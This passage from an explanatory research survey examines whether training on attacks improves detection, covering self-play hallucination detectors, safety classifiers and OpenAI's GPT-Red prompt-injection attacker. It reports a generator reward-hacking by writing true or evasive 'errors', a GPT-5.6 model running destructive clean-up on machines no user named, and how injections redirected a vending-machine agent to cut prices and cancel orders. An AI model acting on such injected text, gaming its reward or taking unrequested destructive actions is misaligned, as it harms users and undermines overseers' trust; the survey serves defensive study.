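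Even a clear win for the attack course would be hard to interpret, because students who learn attack techniques also see more attacks, and that exposure could explain the benefit. Finding flaws is only part of detection, and a count of the real flaws found leaves out false alarms. But finding a flaw before anyone exploits it is a large part of a security specialist's job, and practice at attacking could help with that even if it does not help people recognise an attack in progress.

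### People who write with ChatGPT

The most accurate detectors in this section had no special training. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired people to read 300 non-fiction articles and decide whether a person or an AI had written each one. Those who often used language models for writing did extremely well, and the majority vote of five of them was wrong about only one article. The group did better than most of the automatic detectors in the study, even when the researchers disguised AI text with paraphrasing and other methods.

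The articles included both human and AI writing, so the group could not have achieved this by calling everything AI-generated. But a majority vote overstates how accurate the individuals are. If the five people made their mistakes independently, each could have been wrong about 7% of the articles and the group would still have made only about one mistake.

This looks more like the result of reading AI text than of practice in producing it. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a report decides what it should contain and may edit the result, but the model writes most of the sentences. Over months, the user reads a lot of text they know is AI-written and can compare it with text they know people wrote. Editing might add something, since a person who keeps removing the same phrase will probably notice it elsewhere. However, Russell and colleagues did not assign people to use ChatGPT, so the frequent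 users may have been unusually careful readers to begin with.

In Tang and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, an hour of reading posts labelled as false did not reliably make people better at spotting fake news. The frequent ChatGPT users had probably read far more, but the material also differs. The expert readers relied heavily on particular words, along with subtler features of the writing. A language model can repeat these in articles on any subject, whereas false headlines have many authors and need not share a style. Exposure may therefore work well when attacks come from one source with a recognisable style, but that style can change. The AI articles came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro, which developers have since replaced with newer models, and a reader who learned to recognise the old ones might need to learn again.

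### People who oversee AI systems

Developers and security researchers already spend a lot of time attacking AI systems. In red-teaming, people try to make a system misbehave so that its developer can fix the weakness. In prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into material the system will read, such as a web page or an email, hoping the system will follow them. Some games let players practise prompt injection against a language model. None of the studies above tested whether such practice makes people better at spotting an AI system's misbehaviour, so any conclusion about overseers has to be extrapolated from the tasks they did test.

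Which study is most relevant depends on what an overseer has to detect. The phishing study is the closest comparison for overseers who must notice malicious instructions sent to an AI system, because writing prompt injections lets them practise on the same kind of content. The study randomly assigned people to make attacks or sort them, and tested everyone on both attacks and harmless items. Making attacks produced no overall advantage. A company training people for this job would have at least as much reason to have them sort malicious and harmless messages, with feedback, as to have them write attacks.

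Red-teaming gives people who need to detect an AI system's misbehaviour less practice at producing it than it seems to, because they write the prompts but the system produces the misbehaviour. They read the misbehaviour, much like the frequent ChatGPT users who became good at recognising AI text without writing most of it. Those users' accuracy gives some reason to hope that long experience with a system's outputs helps people recognise its habits. But recognising AI-written text is different from recognising misbehaviour, since a reader can identify a model's prose from its style and still miss a false claim or a planted bug.

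The results for particular types of phishing link are the most relevant to code reviewers who plant bugs for practice, because these reviewers make the same sort of thing they will later have to find. These results suggest that reviewers might get better at finding the kinds of bug they planted, while raising more false alarms and perhaps overlooking kinds they never thought of planting.

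## Detectors trained against a generator that learns to fool them

A reviewer who plants bugs for practice can only plant the kinds they think of. AI developers can produce attacks they wouldn't have thought of by training a second model, the generator, to make items the detector gets wrong. They then train the detector on those items, and as it improves, the generator has to learn new ways to fool it.

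These experiments can show how much a detector gains from exposure to attacks, and whether it matters that the attacks keep changing. They can't test whether generating attacks makes a model better at detecting them, because the generator and detector are separate models.

### Earlier versions of the idea

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues made this kind of contest famous in 2014 with generative adversarial networks. One network produces fake images, and the other learns to tell them from real ones. Researchers mostly wanted the images and had little use for the detector after training.

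In 2024, OpenAI researchers used a prover–verifier game to make a language model's solutions easier to check. They trained the model together with a weaker one that scored its solutions. *SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the stronger model's performance suffered. Also in 2024, OpenAI trained critic models to find errors in code into which people had deliberately inserted bugs, so the critics saw the bugs but did not practice making them. More recent systems use a model to insert the errors, as OpenAI has done with GPT-Red, a separate attacker that it uses to harden its own models.

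### How Hallucination Self-Play works

*Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to hallucinations, meaning claims in a model's answer that contradict or aren't supported by the document it was supposed to rely on. Most hallucinations are accidents, but the paper's generator writes them on purpose, so they count as attacks.

The generator and detector start from the same base model, in the main experiments a small open one with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The detector first learns from RAGTruth, a collection of model-written answers in which people have marked the hallucinated parts. The generator gets only a prompt that asks for a plausible but wrong answer. Each round of self-play then goes as follows:

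1. The researchers freeze the detector and train the generator. The generator reads a question and some passages and writes a false answer. The detector judges that answer ten times, with enough randomness for its verdicts to differ, and the generator's reward depends on how often it is caught.
2. They freeze the improved generator and have it write a new batch of false answers. They keep those that the current detector sometimes catches and sometimes misses.
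3. They mix these with an equal number of faithful answers, which the base model writes, and train the detector on the mixture. The detector earns 1 for each right verdict and 0 for each wrong one.

If p is the share of the ten tries in which the detector catches the false answer, the generator's reward is:

r = 0 if p = 0

r = 1 − p otherwise

An answer that the detector catches 2 times out of 10 earns the generator a reward of 0.8, and one that it catches 9 times earns 0.1. An answer that it never catches earns nothing, even though fooling the detector every time is the perfect deception, because the detector can't learn from it. Reinforcement learning favours tries that went well over those that went badly, and a detector that always fails has no successful tries to favour. Another reason to give no reward is that an answer that never gets caught may simply be true.

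The two models exchange no parameters, so the detector can learn what the generator has learned about deception only from the answers the generator writes. The detector is like a student who sorts real emails from forged ones, is told the correct label each time, and gets the forgeries from someone who studies the student's mistakes.

### How the generator cheated

The easiest way to write an "error" that a good detector rarely flags is to write something true. The generator learned to do this, and it received high rewards for faithful answers that the training process labelled as hallucinations. Training the detector on such data would penalize it for correct judgments.

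Yang and colleagues stopped this with two automatic checks, and a response has to pass at least one to earn a reward. The first is whether the generator's response leaves out the correct answer, which is known because the questions come from a quiz-like dataset. The second is whether the response mentions a person, place or other named entity that appears in neither the question nor the passages.

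The generator then learned to exploit another loophole by avoiding the question. One of the researchers' examples asks what year a particular English chemist died. The answer "1905" is a hallucination. The answer that he was a prominent chemist of the mid-19th century is true but useless, and it passes the first check because it gives no year. The researchers added a penalty of −1 for refusals and evasive answers.

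They tested these safeguards on 500 questions and read ten responses from each version by hand. With all the safeguards, nine of the ten were real hallucinations. Without the two checks, none were, although the generator received the maximum reward on all 500. (The average reward in that test was 1.0, but the published formula allows at most 0.9 with ten tries, so the test must have scored responses somewhat differently.) Ten responses are enough to show that the unchecked version had failed completely, but too few to say how clean the final data were, since nine out of ten is compatible with a true rate as low as about 55%. The safeguards also make training less efficient, because only 91 of the 500 responses were usable.

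This problem limits the method to cases where someone can easily confirm that an attack is genuine. This is easy for a quiz question with a known answer, but not for many of the things an overseer would like to detect.

### One round and several

The researchers tested two versions of the detector on RAGTruth, one that gives its verdict directly and one that writes out its reasoning first. They report F1, which combines recall (the share of hallucinated answers that the detector flags) with precision (the share of flagged answers that are hallucinated).

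The direct version, which had only one round of self-play, raised F1 from 78.9 to 80.5 for a detector built on Qwen and from 77.3 to 78.4 for one built on Llama. The table shows the reasoning version's results, averaged over question answering, summaries and descriptions of structured data.

| Training of the reasoning detector | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on its own successful reasoning | 59.1 | 79.6 | 67.4 |
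| Reinforcement learning on human labels | 63.1 | 79.6 | 70.1 |
| Self-play, round 1 | 69.9 | 77.1 | 72.9 |
| Self-play, round 2 | 70.8 | 77.5 | 73.8 |
| Self-play, round 3 | 72.4 | 77.2 | 74.3 |

Most of the gain came in the first round, and the next two added 0.9 and 0.5 points. Yang and colleagues point out that the final score nearly matches the 74.5 scored by GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024. But the direct version scored 78.9 before any self-play, so the reasoning detector is mainly of interest as a test of the method.

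F1 ignores correctly accepted answers, so some of this gain could come from the detector simply flagging more answers. F1 rises whenever the share of real hallucinations among the newly flagged answers is more than half the current F1, or about 35% here. In question answering, the third-round detector caught about 9 more of every 100 hallucinated answers than the detector trained on human labels, and raised about 12 more false alarms. Most of its extra flags were wrong, yet F1 rose from 69.7 to 71.1. The tradeoff was better for descriptions of structured data, where it caught 16 more and raised about 4 more false alarms, even though the self-play had used only question answering.

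The direct version gives cleaner evidence that the detector got better at telling hallucinated answers from sound ones. In question answering and summaries, the Qwen detector caught 3 or 4 more of every 100 hallucinated answers after self-play, with practically no increase in false alarms, so the improvement looks real, though small.

### What a weak opponent does

To test whether the generator needs to keep learning, the researchers gave the detector the same amount of training against a fixed generator. They used a smaller base model and LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 hallucination tests. The scores are macro-F1, which averages the F1 for hallucinated and faithful answers and so gives more weight to false alarms.

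| | Before self-play | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator that keeps learning | 82.5 | 83.8 | 84.4 |
| Generator that stays fixed | 82.5 | 83.3 | 73.6 |

Whether the generator learned made little difference in the first round. In the second, the detector trained against the fixed generator became much worse than it had been before any self-play. Yang and colleagues conclude that the gains over several rounds come from the generator's development and not from extra training alone. That is reasonable, but the 11-point gap in the second round exaggerates the benefit. A developer with a fixed generator would see the score drop and keep the first-round detector, which is only 1.1 points behind the best result. These are also single scores without margins of error, and some losses don't show in the average. On the part of LLM-AggreFact that comes from RAGTruth, the source of the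 detector's initial training data, the score fell from 93.5 to 88.1 over two rounds of full self-play.

SPC, a 2025 self-play critic that checks mathematical reasoning step by step, had the same problem with weak opponents. Its "sneaky generator" tries to turn a correct step into a wrong one, and a critic that started from the same base model judges the altered step. To verify that the step is now wrong, a third model tries several times to finish the problem from the original step and from the altered one. The altered step counts as wrong only if the success rate drops from at least 75% to zero. The winner of each contest gets +1 and the loser gets −1.

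One round of this raised the critic's score on ProcessBench, a test with equal numbers of correct and wrong steps, from 70.8% to 76.8%. For the second round, Chen and colleagues first paired the improved critic with the improved generator, but the generator fooled the critic only 13.2% of the time. The critic that came out of this pairing scored 72.0%, losing most of the gain. They then collected attacks by pairing the improved generator with the original critic, which the generator fooled 32.5% of the time. A critic trained on those attacks and the first round's scored 77.7%.

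In both systems, more training on attacks that had become too easy made the detector worse. Chen and colleagues suspect overfitting, in which a model adapts too closely to its training examples. Whatever the cause, training a monitor on a fixed collection of attacks for as long as the budget allows could make it worse.

We can also separate discrimination from bias in SPC's results, because its developers report the critic's accuracy on correct and wrong steps separately. The table converts those figures into d′ and c for two tests. A negative c again means a bias toward calling steps wrong.

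| | Wrong steps flagged | Correct steps flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PRM800K** | | | | |
| Before self-play | 74.2% | 32.2% | 1.11 | −0.09 |
| Round 1 | 86.1% | 40.6% | 1.32 | −0.42 |
| Round 2 | 76.9% | 25.2% | 1.40 | −0.03 |
| **DeltaBench** | | | | |
| Before self-play | 64.0% | 54.1% | 0.26 | −0.23 |
| Round 1 | 49.3% | 31.6% | 0.46 | +0.25 |
| Round 2 | 52.8% | 31.8% | 0.54 | +0.20 |

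The critic's discrimination improved on both tests in both rounds, but its bias shifted with no clear pattern. After one round, it flagged steps as wrong much more readily on PRM800K and much less readily on DeltaBench. Results on wrong steps alone would therefore have made the first round look like a great success on PRM800K and a failure on DeltaBench.

DeltaBench also tests transfer, because its steps come from models that reason at much greater length than those in the training data. The critic improved there too, but its d′ of 0.54 is still poor, and it missed nearly half the errors.

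### Whether the detector needs to take part

If the detector improves only because it sees the attacks, another model trained on the same attacks should improve just as much without training against the generator. This comparison would be close to a yoked control, but it would test the effect of being the generator's target rather than the effect of generating attacks, since neither model generates any.

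*Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) comes close to running this comparison. Its detector, DuoGuard, labels messages to and from a chatbot as harmful or harmless in four languages. The generator rewrites labelled examples in a chosen language, with the goal of producing versions that still fit their labels but that the detector misclassifies. The versions that fool the detector go into its training set. The generator rewrites both harmful and harmless examples, so the detector also learns from its false alarms.

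The researchers then trained two other models on the finished dataset. These models were never trained against the generator, but they had average F1 scores of 75.7 and 76.2 on six English tests, compared with 74.9 for DuoGuard. They were larger than DuoGuard, which may have helped them, so the comparison is not exact. The researchers also retrain DuoGuard from scratch in each round, so everything it gained from earlier rounds is in the dataset. This is another reason to think that taking part in the rounds adds little beyond what is in the dataset.

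On this view, adversarial training is a way of collecting good examples. Any detector can then train on them, much as a phishing course could reuse the best emails from previous years. But the examples target the weaknesses of a particular detector, and a very different one may have other weaknesses.

The contest's own contribution to DuoGuard's score is less clear. DuoGuard averaged 74.9, well above the best competing model's 63.4, but it had also trained on about two million existing labelled examples. Of those, 81% were in English, while 87% of the first batch of generated examples were in other languages. The gains in Spanish and German after the first round may therefore have come more from adding examples in those languages than from the examples being difficult.

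Deng and colleagues also offer a proof that an idealised version of their contest settles down. They write it as a minimax game, in which the detector tries to make a quantity small and the generator tries to make it large:

min over D, max over G: E[−log p_D(y | x)] − β · KL(G ‖ G₀)

The first term is the detector's average loss on the generator's texts, where x is a text and y its correct label. The second penalises the generator for moving away from its starting version, G₀, and β sets the size of the penalty. The proof shows that, for a suitable β, repeated updates lead to a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing alone. It assumes that each side can adopt the mathematically best response in every round, which real networks only approximate. The equilibrium is a defence only against this generator, which is kept near its starting point, so another attacker could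 still do something the generator never tried.

A detector may not need training on the attacks. Olmo, Zhang and Tracy (2026) found in *Simulated Control Evaluations* that describing simulated attack strategies to a monitor of AI agents improved its detection of attacks it had not seen.

### Recognising AI-written text

Detectors of AI-written text are a good test of transfer because there are many ways to disguise such text. *Iron Sharpens Iron* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes GREATER, a system that trains a detector alongside an attacker. The attacker changes a few important words in a machine-written text until the detector classifies it as human writing. Both models update at every training step.

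The researchers tested GREATER against its own attacker and 16 other ways of altering text. The attack success rate was the share of correctly detected machine texts that escaped detection once altered. Averaged over all 17 attacks, this rate was 45.2% for an ordinary detector and 5.5% for GREATER. On the 16 attacks that GREATER had not trained against, the rate fell from 42% to 3%, while against its own attacker it fell from 97% to 46%.

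The detector did worst against its training opponent, because that opponent was by far the strongest of the 17 attackers and tries out changes on the detector until one works. Training against a strong attacker therefore gave good protection from weaker ones, but much less from an equally strong one that could keep probing. In a small test, the training opponent also got every text past GPTZero, a commercial detector that it had not trained against.

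Detectors trained on fixed examples of one disguise transferred much less well to others. One detector, trained on texts with small edits to characters and formatting, missed only 5% of such texts but 55% of paraphrased ones. When Li and colleagues trained their own detector on fixed attack texts, it still missed 34% of paraphrased texts after six passes through the data, compared with 3.5% when the attacker kept learning. This is much stronger evidence that training against a changing opponent helps than the 1.1-point difference in Hallucination Self-Play.

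However, the attack success rate counts only machine-written text, so it leaves out false alarms. The researchers report accuracy and F1 for German and Urdu, which allow a rough estimate of the false alarm rate if about half of the texts were human-written and F1 refers to the machine-written ones. On those assumptions, GREATER wrongly flagged about half of the human texts in German and two-thirds of those in Urdu, which would make it useless in practice in those languages. The ordinary detector was slightly worse, at about 60% and 70%, so the adversarial training does not seem to have increased false alarms there. The English results don't show whether it did in English.

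Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship*, used a fixed attacker, which is simpler than one that adapts to the detector. Their detector sorts texts into four classes: human-written, lightly edited by AI, heavily rewritten by AI, and fully AI-generated. They used an existing paraphrasing program to make copies of the AI-involved texts and added these to the detector's training data.

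The table shows the detector's accuracy before and after this addition for the case where GPT-4o produced the AI-involved training texts. The first two tests mix human texts with AI-involved ones. The tests with the familiar paraphraser also include unaltered AI-involved texts.

| | News | Stories | Scientific papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar paraphraser | 77% → 95% | 87% → 93% | 57% → 62% |
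| Unfamiliar paraphraser (GPT-5.1) | 62% → 87% | 63% → 65% | 75% → 63% |
| Unaltered text from an unfamiliar generator (Claude) | 94% → 91% | 96% → 90% | 72% → 66% |

For news, the detector got much better at detecting text rewritten by the paraphraser it had trained on, and it kept most of that improvement on text rewritten by a different paraphraser. It lost a little accuracy on unaltered text from another generator. When the researchers trained it on Claude's texts and tested it on GPT-4o's, its accuracy stayed about the same (90% and 91%).

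In the other columns, almost none of the improvement on stories carried over to the unfamiliar paraphraser, and accuracy on it fell by 12 points for scientific papers. The sample of papers was small, with only 204 human originals, and results for them were much better when Claude had produced the training texts (50% to 73% with the unfamiliar paraphraser). Even so, a developer who had tested only on news would have greatly overestimated how well the training transfers.

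The detector may also have learned a shortcut. The researchers paraphrased only texts with AI involvement, and they note that the paraphrasing program leaves stylistic traces of its own, so any such trace showed that a text was not purely human. The results for news fit this explanation. With the unfamiliar paraphraser, F1 for recognising human texts rose from 0.69 to 0.98 after the extra training, but the detector still often confused light AI editing with heavy rewriting.

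Adding more examples from the same paraphraser soon helped much less. The first quarter of the paraphrased news texts raised accuracy from 77% to 91%, and the rest raised it to 95%. Including texts paraphrased twice did not help further. Zhao and colleagues chose a fixed paraphraser partly because training an attacker and a detector together takes a lot of computing power. Their news results suggest that a modest set of fixed examples can provide much of the benefit when the disguise is predictable. Li and colleagues' results suggest that fixed examples are not enough when attackers can choose among many disguises. Nobody has compared the two approaches on the same texts with the same measure of false alarms.

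## GPT-Red: a separate attacker used to harden OpenAI's models

The detectors described so far were mostly small models that only had to label texts. OpenAI has used a far larger version of the same kind of contest to protect models that read email, browse the web and write code for their users. It trained a model called GPT-Red to attack its other models, then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which came out in July 2026. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe this in *GPT-Red* as the largest documented safety training run. It took about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on one of its recent GPT-5 models.

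### Prompt injection

Prompt injection works because an AI assistant receives its developer's rules, its user's request and the contents of every email or web page it opens all as text. In a direct injection, someone types the attack into the chat to override the developer's rules. In an indirect injection, the attacker's instructions are in outside material, such as an email. OpenAI teaches its models an instruction hierarchy, in which the developer's rules outrank the user's requests and both outrank anything in a web page or file.

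The defender succeeds here if it finishes the user's task without doing what the attacker wanted. It doesn't have to label anything. The usual measure is robustness, the share of attacks the model withstands (100% minus the attack success rate).

### How the training works

OpenAI began training GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time. For each round, the training system takes an ordinary task, such as answering a question from a set of files, and chooses a defender, a harmful goal and a place for the attack. GPT-Red usually sees the user's latest message and the original text at that place. It writes a draft, tries it on the defender and revises it after seeing the result. When GPT-Red submits a final version, the defender resumes the task with the attack in place, and only this last run counts.

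Trying out drafts helps the attacker. In a separate test with an attacker that was not learning, refining one attack step by step worked better than making the same number of independent attempts.

GPT-Red earns a reward only if the defender takes the harmful action and the attack stays within the rules. The rules limit GPT-Red to what a real attacker could reach, such as the text of one web page but not the search tool that found it. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules. Hallucination Self-Play needed similar checks.

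The defender must both resist the attack and complete the original task to earn its reward, so it can't earn rewards by refusing to open any email. GPT-Red also practised jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get harmful help that the model should refuse. In that training, the defender's reward depends on how harmless its answer is, so the reward alone doesn't discourage it from refusing harmless requests.

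The attacker and defender both learn from each round. Wallace and colleagues observed that the attack success rate rose when the attacker found a new strategy and fell when the defender learned to resist it. The attacks started simple and became more elaborate during training, so the defender faced harder attacks as it improved.

### Why GPT-Red trained against many defenders

In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Once an attacker finds one kind of attack that works, it gains little by looking for another, and a defender trained on its output learns to resist only that kind. OpenAI's earlier *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* also reports that automated attackers tended either to repeat known strategies or to produce new ones that didn't work.

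To solve this, the researchers trained GPT-Red against a varied population of defenders, including some that were very robust to particular kinds of attack. An attack that beats one defender may fail against another, so the attacker does better if it probes each one for its own weaknesses. In one experiment, the researchers trained an attacker against nine defenders that were not learning, then tried the attacks it had found for each defender on the other eight. The attacks did not always work, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them to particular defenders.

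The defenders also have to keep improving. When the researchers trained only the attacker, it did well against the model it had practised on but worse against others, and it was more likely to settle on a few strategies.

If attacks tailored to one model often fail on another, replaying stored attacks on a new model will make it look safer than it is against an attacker who has studied it. Several of the tests of GPT-5.6 replay stored attacks.

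GPT-Red became a very good attacker. OpenAI tested it in a copy of a 2025 competition in which people tried to inject prompts into AI agents. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the post that announced the system, GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human competitors. As an attacker, GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it couldn't test its attacks first, and much better when it could. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red also attacked a real AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

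### Attackers that learn and attackers that don't

The paper's best evidence about exposure comes from a smaller controlled experiment on direct injections. The researchers trained copies of a small GPT-5 model against three attackers. The first was a language model told to attack but not trained for it, the second was the same kind of model but could try out its drafts, and the third learned alongside the defender. The defender that faced the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust to attacks held out from training.

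This agrees with Li and colleagues' results for detectors of AI-written text, where an attacker that kept learning gave much better protection than a fixed set of attacks. An attacker that learns produces attacks that are both stronger and aimed at the defender's current weaknesses, and neither experiment shows which of these helped. Training another defender on a recording of the same attacks would separate the two effects.

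GPT-5.6 was closer to that other defender. According to OpenAI's post, GPT-Red finished training before it generated attacks for GPT-5.6, so the two never improved against each other. If GPT-5.6 still became much more robust, a developer can apparently run the expensive contest once and train later models on the results. The two extra models trained on DuoGuard's finished dataset also support this. But OpenAI did not train a version of GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red while GPT-Red was still learning, so nobody knows whether that would have worked better.

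### What GPT-5.6 withstands

Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 on material held out from its training. They ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often each succeeded against a defender, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out one dataset from each area, such as web search, and the whole area of coding agents. GPT-5.6 withstood more than 50% of the attacks in every test, and 89% in the best one.

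Other tests gave much better results:

- When GPT-Red made new attacks on GPT-5.6 in the competition scenarios, fewer than 4% succeeded.
- None of the attacks that people had written for the 2025 competition worked. The automatic grader recorded one success, but a human check found that it was a grading error.
- On direct injections, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, failed against only 0.05% of GPT-Red's attacks.

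The gap between 50% and 96% probably comes mostly from how the researchers chose the attacks. The stronger half consists of attacks that had already worked, while the figure of under 4% is an average over all of GPT-Red's attempts, including its failures. Wallace and colleagues also say that labelling and scoring errors prevent any model from reaching 100% on some tests. Training on weak attacks therefore carried over to stronger ones and to unfamiliar kinds of task, but a large share of the attacks in at least one of these sets may still have worked.

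The perfect score against human attacks is less impressive than it sounds, because people wrote those attacks for the models of 2025 and had no chance to adjust them to GPT-5.6. Gray Swan's *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised*, the organiser's account of the competition, reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Even in the competition, only 0.5% of attempts on the most robust model succeeded.

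GPT-5.6 also had an advantage in the test against GPT-Red because it had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, while GPT-Red had never trained against GPT-5.6. In the researchers' controlled experiments, later versions of the attacker were almost always better than earlier ones at breaking a given defender, so a successor to GPT-Red that trained against GPT-5.6 would probably succeed more than 4% of the time.

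### How much of the gain came from GPT-Red

OpenAI compares GPT-5.6 mainly with earlier models. GPT-5.1 withstood 5.2% of attempts at one class of direct attack that an early version of GPT-Red had discovered, and GPT-5.6 withstood 95.9%. A gain that large on that class is hard to explain without the training on GPT-Red's attacks. The comparison is weaker evidence that this training improved robustness in general, because the two models differ in many other ways and Wallace and colleagues don't report results for a version of GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red.

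OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives scores on two older tests. The first uses known attacks through connected services such as email, and the second uses stronger attacks through web search and other tools.

| Attacks withstood | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected services | 64.9% | 97.1% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Search and other tools | 42.3% | 56.8% | 69.7% | 91.0% |

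Most of the gain on the first test, a jump from 64.9% to 97.1%, came with GPT-5.2. The paper says OpenAI began using attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors with that model, while the announcement says it began with GPT-5.3. If the announcement is right, something other than those attacks caused the jump. Results on the second test improved more steadily, which could reflect the use of increasingly strong attackers or a general improvement in the models.

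### Tests by outsiders

Gray Swan, which ran the 2025 competition, also maintains a benchmark of indirect injections. It is a better test of transfer than OpenAI's own, because GPT-Red did not write the attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its rival model Claude Opus 5 included results for OpenAI's models, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the figures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) later reported results on a newer set of 1,810 Gray Swan attacks.

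The table compares these with the success rates of GPT-Red's own indirect attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives those rates for the three GPT-5.6 models, including the cheaper two, Terra and Luna. Lower numbers are better in every column. The two Gray Swan columns aren't comparable because they use different attacks.

| | GPT-Red's attacks, per attempt | Gray Swan, July, within 15 attempts | Gray Swan, September, within 15 attempts |
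|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | | 20.8% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% | |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% | | 8.5% |

Wallace and colleagues found that each new model was more robust to GPT-Red than the last. But GPT-5.6 Sol was hardly better than GPT-5.5 against Gray Swan's attacks, so moving to a much stronger attacker brought little visible benefit against attacks from elsewhere. This doesn't show that the whole approach failed to transfer, because OpenAI had already trained GPT-5.5 on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors.

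The three GPT-5.6 models also rank in opposite orders on the two tests. Luna did best against GPT-Red and worst against Gray Swan's attacks, where an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded more than twice as often against Luna as against Sol. The differences on OpenAI's test are under one percentage point and may be noise, so a developer who had only that test would have thought the three models about equally safe. All three may have learned what GPT-Red's attacks look like, while only the largest learned much about injections in general. The largest model may also be better at keeping track of what its user asked for.

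GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is better evidence that the training transfers. OpenAI scaled up the GPT-Red approach further for this model, and the success rate of Gray Swan's newer attacks within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%. That is about a threefold reduction, compared with an eighteenfold reduction for GPT-Red's attacks. Some of the improvement may not come from training on attacks, because Gray Swan tested a version of Astra with safeguards switched on, and Astra is also more capable in other respects.

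In the July results, the attack success rate against Claude Opus 5 was only 2.0% within 15 attempts. Anthropic did not use GPT-Red, so a model can become robust without training against it, though Anthropic does train its models to resist attacks.

Even when a single attempt rarely succeeds, an attacker who keeps trying has a good chance of success. In the July results, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time with one attempt and 20.0% of the time with 15. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* likewise notes that OpenAI's rate of about 3.8% would let many attacks through over hundreds or thousands of attempts.

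### Jailbreaks and the model's own conduct

GPT-5.6's resistance to injections did not carry over to jailbreaks. In OpenAI's tests, Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5 against attackers that adapt over a long conversation. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red had trained less on jailbreaks and on attacks spread over several messages, so the result is what we would expect if models mostly learn to resist the kinds of attack they practise against.

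Astra did better than earlier models on jailbreaks. Half of the prompts in OpenAI's fixed tests came from an attacker that had produced none of Astra's training data, and OpenAI says the attackers in its conversation tests were also quite different from those used in training. These results are good evidence that robustness to one attacker transfers to another within the same general kind of attack.

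A model that resists an attacker's instructions can still misbehave when there is no attacker. In simulated coding work inside OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol more often took serious actions that a user would object to than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. Examples from real internal use include running destructive clean-up on machines the user hadn't named. No attacker was involved, so training on injections gave the model no practice at avoiding such actions.

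### Over-refusal

In its announcement, OpenAI says it tested GPT-5.6 on general abilities and on tasks designed to reveal over-refusal, and found that normal capabilities were unaffected. It concludes that the model had become better at resisting malicious instructions and was not simply refusing more. That may well be true, especially since the training rewarded defenders for finishing their tasks. But OpenAI gives no rates for GPT-5.6 before and after the training, so readers can't tell how large a change the tests could have missed.

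According to the system card for Astra, the model handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 and refused fewer harmless ones. Moving the threshold for refusal can't improve both results, so Astra must have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. These tests used requests from users, though, and injections raise a slightly different problem. People often want an assistant to follow instructions it finds in a file, such as the steps for installing a program. A model that ignored every instruction in a file would do very well on a test made up only of attacks. A fair test would also include harmless instructions that the user wants followed, just as a test of spotting false headlines needs true ones.

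### Withstanding an attack and reporting it

Training rewarded GPT-5.6 for ignoring malicious instructions and completing the task, but did not require it to report them. In several of the examples Wallace and colleagues print, the model identifies the inserted text as malicious in its reasoning before moving on, while in others it continues the task and shows no sign of having noticed. The researchers do not measure how often the model recognises an attack, or how often it mistakes harmless text for one.

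This may not matter much to an assistant's user, whose data stays safe either way, but it matters a great deal for a monitor, whose job is to raise the alarm. A security team would also want to know that someone had tried to attack the company's assistant 500 times that week, even if every attempt failed. Robustness is still useful to a monitor, because the material it reads could contain instructions aimed at it. But a monitor could ignore all those instructions and still miss sabotage in the code it was checking.

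GPT-5.6 made none of the attacks it trained on, so its results are evidence about exposure and feedback. GPT-Red made those attacks, but Wallace and colleagues tested it only as an attacker. They did not test it as a defender or ask it to pick out injections from a mixture of attacks and harmless text. GPT-5.5 would have been a natural comparison, since GPT-Red began as a copy of it.

OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models that the public can use so that those models don't acquire its skill at attacking. Self-RedTeam, an academic system, instead trains one model as both attacker and defender.

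## One model trained in both roles

GPT-Red and GPT-5.6 had separate weights, so whatever GPT-Red learned by attacking stayed in GPT-Red. A single model trained in both roles uses the same weights for both, so practice at making attacks could directly help it defend, for example by teaching it how people disguise harmful requests. The practice could also make no difference to its defense, or make it worse.

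*Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (2024) describes an early version of this set-up. A single model played both sides of a word game in which an attacker tries to trick a defender into saying a secret word. In each round, a frozen copy of the model played against itself, and the researchers trained the model on those games. Their goal was to improve reasoning rather than detection. More recent systems use one model to both plant and repair bugs, or to both write and answer harmful prompts.

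### Planting bugs and repairing them

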